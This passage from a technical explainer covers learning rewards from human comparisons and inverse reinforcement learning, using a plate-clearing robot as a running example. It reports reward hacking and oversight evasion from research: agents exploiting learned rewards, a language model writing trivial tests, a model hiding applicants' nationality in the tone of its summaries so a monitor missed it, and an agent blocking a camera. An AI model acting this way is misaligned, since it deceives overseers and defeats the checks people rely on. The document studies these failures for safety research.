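But the steering task was a favourable test. The researchers designed it to check that the method could work, wrote the movement rules by hand, and let the search place the point anywhere. When they tested the digit and steering agents under their training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. The racing game is stronger evidence because ReQueST outperformed the other methods even though the world model was learned from images and the test conditions matched the training conditions. In that game, ReQueST worked best when every clip had to follow the world model's predictions, since freer searches produced clips that people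 would struggle to interpret. Leaving out the search for the lowest predicted reward hurt performance most, because unsafe driving was otherwise rare in the data.

### Human judges in a three-dimensional world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated user with contractors. The agent sees an arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version it can fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours recording careful exploration to train the world model, while judging the imagined clips took 10 hours. The judges drew a curve under each clip to show how good every moment was, which gives more information than a single choice. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 came from searches for clips with the highest and lowest predicted reward.

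The finished agent ate two apples on average, while an agent acting at random ate one, and fell in about half its runs. A standard agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but it fell more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes during the recordings.

A second version of the arena tested tampering. The standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, and the agent learned to push them apart instead of collecting apples. Only ReQueST's agent could do the task. Its reward came from the judges' curves, so moving the blocks didn't increase it, and the judges had also marked going near the blocks as bad.

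The agent did find a flaw in a handwritten part of its reward. Since the curves rose as the agent approached an apple, the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and fell to 0.1 or lower within 15 steps, as it does when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. Rahtz and colleagues also chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the real arena. Doing so would defeat the purpose of the method for a robot whose mistakes are expensive.

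### Choosing a clip and giving a reason

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) found that ReQueST's search took more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip in the racing game. Their method, DROPJ, instead lets a person drive the car inside the world model, including off the road on purpose. Ten drives took five minutes. DROPJ then picks pairs of clips from these drives at random, so it relies on the driver to think of the situations worth asking about.

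For each pair, the person first says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, it gets a label of 1. If both are safe, the person picks one, which gets a label of 0.75. With a label of 0.75, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the preferred clip's total is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ points higher, but with a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Differences in safety therefore tend to affect the learned reward more than differences in speed. For the table-clearing robot, a broken plate could count for more than a lost minute even if people were equally consistent about both.

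After 500 comparisons, the DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain comparisons. It slowed down for bends and earned significantly less reward than the car whose judge could also rate clips as equal. Asking about safety added less than a second per comparison. DROPJ's performance fell only slightly when Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which the car stayed on the road, but the method failed once more than 15% of the safety-related answers were wrong.

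They also present a theorem stating that rewards learned this way put safety first. The argument shows that safety answers influence the reward model more during training, which makes safer driving likely but doesn't guarantee that the planner's best-scoring plan is safe. Ranking several dangers was also complicated. In a version with potholes and other cars, giving collisions a lower weight also made the car hit more potholes, because the collisions knocked it into them.

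### Preferences as a controller's objective

Model predictive control (MPC) is a cycle of planning, acting briefly and planning again. The controller normally minimises a cost function that an engineer has written. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) replaces this with a function trained on human comparisons of pairs of trajectories. The learned function gives each trajectory a cost, and a logistic curve converts the difference between two costs into the probability that a person prefers the lower-cost trajectory. The controller then minimises the learned function, so there is no separate policy to train. Its behaviour should match the person's preferences if the function fits them well.

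This version learns from comparisons that people have already made. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) builds on it with active learning, so the program selects the comparisons as it learns.

A plan's score depends on a reward model of what people want, a world model that predicts what will happen, and a value function that estimates what the situation at the end of the plan is worth. *UBP2* (2026) tracks the uncertainty in all three. It is optimistic both in planning, where it treats uncertainty as a reason to try something, and in selecting comparisons, with the aim of learning from fewer answers. Human comparisons mainly reduce uncertainty about the reward, and the agent needs more experience to learn what its actions do. Optimism is a reasonable way to explore a simulator, but a robot that used it in a real kitchen might handle a stack of plates because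 the outcome was uncertain, and break them.

### What the answers leave out

An imagined clip can mislead the person who judges it. In Rahtz and colleagues' world model, apples flickered in and out of view and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. Contractors had instructions to score unrecognisable scenes as zero, the same as a harmless view of a wall. In the racing experiments, two people independently skipped the same 172 of 600 pairs because of invented details or an unclear choice. Skipping prevents false answers, but it can leave the reward model with little data on the situations that the world model predicts badly.

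A clip that is convincing but wrong is worse than a blurred one. If the robot's world model had trained only on careful carrying, it might show a dropped plate landing intact, and people would judge the clip as if the plate would really not break. Rahtz and colleagues raise a similar problem with a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe state is only an instant from an unsafe one. They suggest training on plastic cups and hoping that the model generalizes to porcelain.

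Clips don't show some harmful effects of a behaviour. The original reward functions for the simulated robots penalised strong motor forces, and Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because viewers can't see such forces. On a real robot, strong forces would still wear out the motors. Short clips also end before many consequences occur, so people may judge what they expect to happen next. A planner that searches extensively for plans with a high learned reward can exploit anything the judges missed.

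The usual model also discards information in people's answers. Ten people who call two clips equal have the same effect on the loss as five who strongly prefer one clip and five who strongly prefer the other. In both cases the best fit gives the clips equal total reward, even though the second group disagrees. Preferences can also form a cycle. If two-thirds of people prefer clip A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, the best fit gives all three clips the same total reward and predicts an even split on each pair. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that people said they couldn't compare.

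Allowing people to rate two clips as equal made no significant difference in the racing game, where most preferences were clear. This option could matter more where people's values conflict. According to *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, the reward model may infer the wrong preferences if it ignores how people's answers depart from the Bradley–Terry assumption.

To allow for such departures, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If the reward model scores one clip 10 points higher and the person prefers the other, the loss is then about 3 instead of 10, so one careless click has little effect on the model. The same correction can hide a real objection. Half of the random answers pick the worse clip, which is 5% of all answers. If one person in twenty rejects a clip because they know that the broken plate belonged to their grandmother,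 the reward model cannot distinguish their answers from careless clicks.

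## When human judgements mix means with ends

Suppose one clip shows the robot carrying two of the six plates to the kitchen, and another shows it standing still for a minute. Under the household's formula both clips earn −1, because a minute passes and the table is not yet clear. Most people would still choose the first clip, since it leaves less work. Christiano and colleagues fit their reward model on the assumption that people compare only the rewards collected during the clips. To fit this choice, the model has to assign a reward to carrying plates, which the household wants only as a means to a clear table.

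### Four readings of a choice

The Bradley–Terry model compares two scores, but it leaves open what the scores measure. Four candidates are easiest to compare on three one-minute clips of the robot:

- **Careful:** it starts with a full table and carries two plates singly, and nothing breaks.
- **Lucky stack:** it starts with a full table and carries all the plates in a stack, and nothing breaks.
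- **Idle:** it stands still with two plates left to carry.

In the formulas, a clip runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$, and rewards are not discounted. $V$ is the future reward the person expects from a state, and $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the value functions of the best policy. The numbers are for a person whose expectations are correct.

| The choice expresses | Score of a clip | Careful | Lucky stack | Idle |
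|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received | $\sum r$ | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| Reward plus end value | $\sum r + V(s_T)$ | 6.8 | 9 | 7.9 |
| Regret (lower is better) | $V^*(s_0) - \sum r - V^*(s_T)$ | −0.1 | −2.3 | 1 |
| Advantage | $\sum\,[Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)]$ | 0 | −3.7 | −1 |

Each row ranks the clips differently. Reward received is the same for the careful clip and the idle one. Adding the end value puts the idle clip ahead, because it began with the table nearly clear. Regret corrects for the starting point by measuring how much was lost compared with the best the robot could expect. Advantage also removes luck. The stack had a 20% chance of ending in broken plates, so carrying it was a bad decision even though it went well.

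Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret as a model of human choices. They define regret in general as the advantage total with its sign reversed. The table shows their formula for tasks without chance, where it agrees with the general definition. In one of their examples, one clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Reward received favours the first clip, because only the second contains a penalty.

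Knox and colleagues also collected choices from online workers in a grid-based delivery game. Regret predicted these choices better than reward received did, and the reward functions learned using regret led to behaviour that better matched people's interests. The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well.

Choices based on regret can also give more information than choices based on reward. Suppose a gamble has equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points, and a person compares clips of a win, a loss and a decision not to gamble. Someone who judges only by the reward received ranks the win first and the loss last whether the prize is 9 or 11 points, so their answers can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who judges by regret prefers both gambling clips to the safe one if the prize is 11, and the safe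 clip to both if it is 9.

The readings also lead to different conclusions when a person is mistaken. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, and who wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. This person therefore prefers clips in which the robot moves left. A learner that knows the real layout and reads the choices as advantages will conclude that there is a large reward on the left. If it reads them as reward plus end value, it can attribute the preference to the person's $V$ and still place the reward at the treasure.

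### How a reward model can learn values instead

The standard method assumes that people choose based only on the reward received. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) worked out what the method learns if people actually choose based on that reward plus the value of the state where each option ends.

Take two clips that each make a single step from the same state $s_0$, one to $s_1$ and the other to $s_1'$, with rewards that depend only on the state. The person's scores are $r(s_0) + V(s_1)$ and $r(s_0) + V(s_1')$. The first terms cancel, so the choice depends only on $V(s_1) - V(s_1')$. The reward model scores the same clips as $\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1)$ and $\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1')$. With unlimited answers, the best fit therefore satisfies

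$$\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1') = V(s_1) - V(s_1').$$

If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, with no separate term for the true reward. With longer clips, the method recovers some mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues call such a mixture conflation. They consider tasks that go on indefinitely, in which the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step. Let $r_*$ be the highest possible average. The value $V_*(s)$ is then the expected total, from state $s$ onward, of the amounts by which the rewards exceed or fall short of $r_*$ under the best policy. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if

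$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1. The constants are there because rescaling or shifting a reward doesn't change which policy has the highest average. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation, and single-step comparisons of the kind just described give $\beta = 1$.

### A three-state example

Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that even a small amount of conflation can be disastrous, though it might seem harmless, or even useful, because it rewards the agent for making progress. In household terms, the robot waits for dinner to end (reward 0), carries the plates (reward −1), and then has a clear table (reward $M$). At each step, a waiting robot that tries to move on succeeds with probability $\epsilon$. From the middle state it can move on to the goal or stay, and from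 the goal it always returns to waiting.

Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. A robot that always moves on waits 100 steps on average, so a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 0.19 a step, which is the best possible average. The value function subtracts this average from each step's reward. At the goal, the robot collects 20 and returns to waiting, so the goal is worth 20 − 0.19, or about 19.8, more than the waiting state. The middle state is worth 1.19 less than the goal, or 18.6.

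| Reward used | Waiting | Middle | Goal | Average if the robot moves on | Average if it stays in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| Proxy with one error | 0 | 1 | 20 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Value function as proxy | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 | 0.38 | 18.6 |

With a proxy reward of 1 in the middle state, staying there earns almost five times as much per step as clearing tables. The robot therefore holds the plates forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst of any policy. The same happens with any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the middle state, or any blend of reward and value with $\beta$ above about 6%.

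The general theorem applies to any minimum degree of conflation $\beta > 0$, however small. If $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, the policy with the highest proxy average has a true average of −1. The proof requires $\epsilon < \beta/3$ and $M > 9/\beta^2$, so for 10% conflation the goal must be worth more than 900. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the numbers above show. A separate theorem covers rewards learned from single-step comparisons, where $\beta = 1$. In that case, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the robot stays in the middle for any goal worth more than about 1.01.

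### When conflation does harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to the conflation of means with ends. High-reward states can't be visited often, and some high-value states can be visited often but yield much less than the average reward.

If the average wait for the next dinner were shorter than 19 steps, a proxy reward of 1 in the middle state would do no harm, because the robot would earn more by clearing tables. The robot also could not exploit the reward if it were unable to stay in the middle state. The degree to which the judgements mix means with ends matters too. When the value function itself is the proxy reward, the robot earns more by staying whenever the average wait is longer than about 1.1 steps.

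In a real case from 2018, Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. According to Marklund and colleagues, the game then ends, so the agent can earn the reward for finishing only once, but it can stand on the top rung for any length of time. The learned reward was high there because people expected the key to follow, and the trained agent stayed on the rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, an agent kept moving left and right below the window where a suspect was hiding.

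Rewards written by hand can also cause the problem, as the looping racing boat's did. People also tend to reward good decisions directly. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues, which found that human feedback often reflects how good an action is compared with the best one available. An agent that treats this feedback as immediate reward may have a reason to stay in states that people don't value.

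Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts might reward these short successes. Since a cured patient no longer needs therapy, the system could get more reward by repeating one-minute exercises than by curing anyone. They did not test this case, but it has both properties.

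The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work and expect their definition to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. Something similar happens with the Atari agents in larger environments, but nobody has measured the degree of conflation there. Including anticipation in a reward model can also help, as it did for Christiano and colleagues' agent in Enduro.

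### Using a value only once

An agent that looks one step ahead behaves correctly with the same numbers that trap a long-run planner. Suppose the value function is the proxy. From the middle state, moving on leads to a state that scores 19.8 and staying leads to one that scores 18.6, so the agent moves on. From the waiting state, trying to move on gives a 1% chance of reaching a state that scores 18.6, while staying gives 0, so the agent tries to move on.

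A value already includes the future, so the agent should count it once. A planner that adds up values over many steps counts the same future success again at every step it delays. This causes failure even when the planner looks only two steps ahead. From the middle state, "move on, then wait" scores 19.8 + 0, "stay twice" scores 37.2, and "stay, then move on" scores 38.4. The planner picks the last of these, stays, and then plans again. Each new plan puts off clearing the table by another step, so the agent never clears it.

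This could easily happen to an agent with a learned world model. The designer may give it a reward model trained on human comparisons and expect better results from searching further ahead. If the reward model has learned values rather than rewards, searching further ahead will make the behaviour worse even when every prediction is correct.

A long-run planner can use such judgements safely if they measure how much each action improves or worsens the situation, as the advantage does. In the example, moving on has an advantage of 0 in every state, staying in the middle has −1.19, and continuing to wait has −0.19. The highest total a planner can get from adding these up is 0, by always moving on.

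*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the discount factor. The shaping theorem gives the same reward when the potential is the best policy's value function. If people choose by regret, the standard method learns an approximate advantage function. This may explain why the method often works well even though people rarely judge by reward received.

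The approximation can still cause trouble because, as with any learned reward, clips of equal length leave its offset undetermined. Standing idle has an advantage of −1 a minute. If the learned numbers are all 1.5 too high, idling earns +0.5 a minute, and the robot can collect this forever by never finishing. To test for such effects, Knox and colleagues used 90 small grid worlds to compare agents that planned ahead, using the learned advantage as a reward, with agents that simply took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the total reward around the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. The planning agent avoids ending the task when this total is positive and seeks the end when it is negative.

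Including clips that continue after the task is over, when there is nothing more to gain or lose, partly corrected the level of the learned numbers.

The same idea could explain a common practice in training chatbots. Developers collect comparisons of single replies, then train the model to maximize each reply's score without considering later turns of the conversation. There would be no good reason to ignore those turns if the scores were ordinary rewards. But raters may be judging how well a reply serves the whole conversation, in which case the scores are closer to advantages and picking the best reply at each turn is correct.

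### Learning reward and value separately

Another solution is to fit two functions to the comparisons, a reward for each step and a value for the state where the clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Although their choices differed, the method recovered the same reward function from both.

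It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. That is almost three times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for one Atari game. The simulated people also followed the assumed choice model exactly, which real people would not.

Fitting both functions is a fairly safe choice when the designer doesn't know how people judge clips. If people judge them by reward received, the learned value can be zero everywhere. If they judge them by advantage, the method recovers the right goals only when their beliefs about the environment are correct.

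Learning is faster if both clips end in the same state, because the end values then cancel. The gain was largest when anticipation strongly influenced the choices. For the table-clearing robot, the designer could let every clip run until the table is clear. People would then see whether the plates ended up in the cupboard or the bin, and would have little left to anticipate. This is practical for a three-minute chore, but for a task that takes months it would defeat the purpose of using short clips.

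### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted judges

The remaining option is to keep people's long-run judgements and make the agent short-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method based on this combination. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For each state $s$, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

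where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't affect the choice, so all the foresight comes from the overseer.

MONA is designed mainly to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action prepares a later one and neither would increase the reward alone. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks, giving both methods the same rewards at each step. In ordinary training, rewards from the end of a task also reinforced the earlier steps.

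In the programming task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward for valid and correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. It earned more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow matched the right answer only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did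 not catch this difference. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its results.

The third task was a grid world in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw this happen, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in a single box, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but there was still a range of horizons at which it did so without blocking the camera.

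The overseer has to judge whether an action looks promising without seeing how it turns out. In one version of the loan task, approval came from passing the summary to a fixed copy of the decision model and checking the result. The trained model learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and its decisions again depended on nationality.

This limits how a designer can combine MONA with a world model. If the overseer sees an accurate simulation of everything the agent would do next and bases approval on the result, the agent has nearly the same incentives as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Basing approval on the overseer's own forecast is safer, but that forecast may be wrong. An overseer who believes the grid wraps around would approve of moving left, and a MONA agent would learn to do so.

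Agents trained with MONA also don't learn plans whose value people can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited and developers could usually detect and correct their reward hacking. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and an agent can still gain approval by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

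## Inferring values from behaviour

The household clears its own table most evenings, so the robot could also learn how much people value the plates by watching them, without asking anyone to compare clips. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". The machine-learning version is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning. It takes recorded behaviour and a model of the world, and searches for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible.

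Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that whether an inferred reward function is good enough depends on what it is for. A robot that only has to copy the household can use a wrong reward function as long as it produces the same movements, but a robot that has to pursue what the household wants by its own means needs a correct one. A planning agent usually needs a correct reward function too, because its plan may look nothing like what a person would do.

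### Three models of the person

Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's actions depend on their rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's original formulation from 2000 treats the person as optimal. A reward function $R$ then fits an observed policy $\pi$ if no other action would have been better in any state:

$$Q^\pi_R(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q^\pi_R(s,a) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

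where $Q^\pi_R$ is the action-value function calculated with $R$. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because all actions tie. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, the first IRL papers dealt with this by choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. In its simplest form, with rewards kept within a fixed range, the method maximises

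$$\sum_s \Big[\,Q^\pi_R(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi(s)} Q^\pi_R(s,a)\Big].$$

The margin breaks ties and has little to do with what the person feels. If the household always carries its plates singly and the plates are worth $p$ points, carrying them singly scores $0.19p - 2$ points more than carrying them in a stack. This margin grows with $p$, so the rule picks the highest $p$ in the permitted range.

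Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian version from 2007 lets the person make mistakes, and makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write this "Boltzmann-rational" policy as

$$\pi_R(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta A^*_R(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta A^*_R(s,a'))},$$

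where $A^*_R$ is the advantage and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate reward a probability:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\prod_t \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the robot thinks the plates are worth either 5 points or 30, with equal probability, and the household chooses between carrying them singly and stacking them. At 5 points, stacking is better by 1.05, so the household would carry the plates singly only 26% of the time. At 30 points, carrying them singly is better by 3.7, and the household would do it 98% of the time. After the robot sees the household carry the plates singly one evening, the probability of 30 points rises from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.26) ≈ 79%. It reaches 93% after two such evenings and 98% after three.

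The robot would learn much more slowly whether the plates are worth 30 points or 300, because both values predict careful carrying almost every time. It would take about 95 careful evenings to make 300 ten times as likely as 30, but a single evening with a stack would practically rule out 300. Under this model, nearly all the evidence about large values comes from how often people make mistakes.

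The maximum-entropy version is the work of Brian Ziebart and colleagues. In its 2010 form, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) + \alpha H(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where the entropy $H$ is highest when all actions are equally likely. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as before, with $\beta = 1/\alpha$, but it uses "soft" action values:

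$$Q^H(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q^H(s',a')\big)\Big].$$

The logarithm makes a state more valuable when it offers more good options. For example, suppose one room has one thing to do, worth 5 points, and another has two things to do, worth 4.5 points each. With $\beta = 1$ and no discounting, the second room has a soft value of 4.5 + ln 2 ≈ 5.2, and this person enters it 55% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational person would enter it 38% of the time. The same behaviour therefore leads to different conclusions about a person's values under the two models, although both describe someone who is "roughly rational".

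### Rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask how much a learner could find out about a person's reward function with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model. They prove that two kinds of change to the reward function have no effect on a Boltzmann-rational person's policy, so data from that policy cannot identify a single reward function. The same two kinds of change have no effect on the maximum-entropy policy.

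Two kinds of change to an agent's rewards leave its behaviour the same. Potential-based shaping adds a bonus that cancels out along every course of events. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Recordings of behaviour also contain no information about rewards for events that can never happen.

An optimal person gives away less. Here a second reward $R_2$ fits as well as the first if there is any function $\psi$ with

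$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s),$$

and the two sides are equal exactly when $a$ is one of the person's best actions. Here $\psi$ serves as a new value function, and the learner may choose it freely. Only the identity of the best actions has to stay the same, so plate values of 11 points and 300 both still fit.

This ambiguity is often harmless. All the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational person rank every policy in the same order, so a robot working in the same kitchen can use any of them. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the dynamics (the probabilities of each action's outcomes) change.

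With a 20% risk of falling, the stack's score of 3 is the average of 9 points for surviving plates and −21 for broken ones. A reward of −5 for surviving plates and +35 for broken ones also averages 3 at that risk, so the household's behaviour can't rule it out. Suppose the household then waxes the floor, and the stack now falls 90% of the time, while carrying plates singly stays as safe as before and still scores 6.7. The stack's true score drops to −18. Under the other reward, its score rises to 31, and the robot carries the stack because the plates will probably break.

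Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, one can choose any expected rewards for the actions and find a reward function that produces them while fitting the old data perfectly. The proof requires reward functions that can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

The designer can remove some of the ambiguity by assuming more. Assuming that a broken plate is equally bad however it broke rules out the strange reward for the stack, because that reward would have to apply to plates carried singly too. Watching people in several environments also helps. Suppose the household buys a tray that cuts the stack's risk to 2%. Carrying plates singly now takes two extra minutes and lowers the risk by only one percentage point, so an optimal household that still does it must value the plates at more than 200 points, and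 one that switches to the tray values them at less.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

People are neither optimal nor Boltzmann-rational. They tend to discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the present and later regretting it. A robot that ignores this might watch someone put off the washing-up every night and wrongly infer that they don't want clean plates.

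People also act on mistaken beliefs. Suppose the household values its plates at 5 points but thinks a stack falls half the time. It will carry the plates one at a time, since it estimates that the stack scores 6.5 and careful carrying 6.95. A robot that knows the true risk is 20%, and assumes the household knows it too, will conclude that the plates are worth more than 10.5 points. The robot will then keep carrying them one at a time, even though the household would prefer the stack if it knew the true risk.

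Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify which errors in the behavioural model the learner can tolerate. They assume unlimited data and require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function.

| Assumed model | Errors that still leave the best policies right | Errors that still leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and a correct model doesn't give the ranking either |
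| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often, in every state | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong $\alpha$ |

The Boltzmann model performs best because it can handle any pattern of mistakes as long as the right action remains the most common. It fails with systematic errors like the household's, where the most common action is wrong.

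A wrong $\beta$ is tolerable in fewer cases than it seems. If a household with $\beta = 1$ carries its plates one at a time 98% of the time because they are worth 30 points, a robot that assumes $\beta = 0.5$ and counts each minute as one point will value them at about 49 points. The robot still ranks the two plans correctly, but because it overvalues the plates, it may choose wrongly when the risks change.

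A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics also removes the guarantee. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. It shows that with any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is not guaranteed to stay below 0.5. Small errors of this kind may therefore have large effects, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that their effects would be small.

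The stack shows how this can happen. A reward of −197 for surviving plates and +803 for broken ones averages 3 at a 20% risk of breakage, so it fits the household's behaviour under a world model with that risk. If the robot then retrains its world model and gets the correct risk of 21%, the stack's score rises from 3 to 13, which is higher than the score for careful carrying. A similar problem arises with discounting. Shaping with a factor of $\gamma_1$, when the person's actual factor is $\gamma_2$, leaves an extra reward of $(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\Phi(s')$ at every step, and the potential $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large. This is a problem for agents with learned world models, because those models are nearly always slightly wrong, and for anyone who has to guess a person's discount rate, because published estimates vary widely.

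Skalse and Abate also prove that nearly opposite rewards can produce nearly identical behaviour in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. This hardly matters when the person is close to indifferent, but it matters more when one option is far better than the rest. If the second-best and third-best options are 15 and 20 points worse than the best, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ will choose the second about once in three million dinners and the third even less often. The robot can't realistically learn which of the two the person prefers, but it will need to know this if the best option becomes unavailable.

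These are worst-case results, so one contrived reward function is enough to defeat a guarantee. A learner that prefers small, simple rewards would be unlikely to assign a reward of +803 to breaking plates. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of the failures, if the true reward remains among them. Their 2024 overview also cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced those errors. Nobody can yet say how accurate a behavioural model has to be.

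### Learning the values and the irrationality together

The robot could try to learn the behavioural model as well, by working out from the household's behaviour both what it wants and how it goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their argument has four premises:

1. A person's behaviour depends on their values and on a decision procedure, which includes all their biases. In symbols, $\pi = p(R)$, where $p$ is the procedure.
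2. Watching someone reveals at most $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann allow the observer to know what the person would do in every situation.
3. Every reward function fits, given a suitable procedure. The proof takes one line: choose the procedure that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation does not pick out the true pair.

The fourth premise matters most, because scientists normally rely on simplicity to choose between theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They describe four false pairs that are simple by this measure. The last column of the table shows what a competent robot would do if it adopted the values inferred from each pair.

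| Inferred decision procedure | Inferred values | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves the same whatever its values | Indifference to everything | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Each action the person takes, for its own sake | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Each action the person does *not* take | Avoid doing what the person would do |
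| The true procedure, applied to values with the sign reversed | The opposite of the true values | Work against the person |

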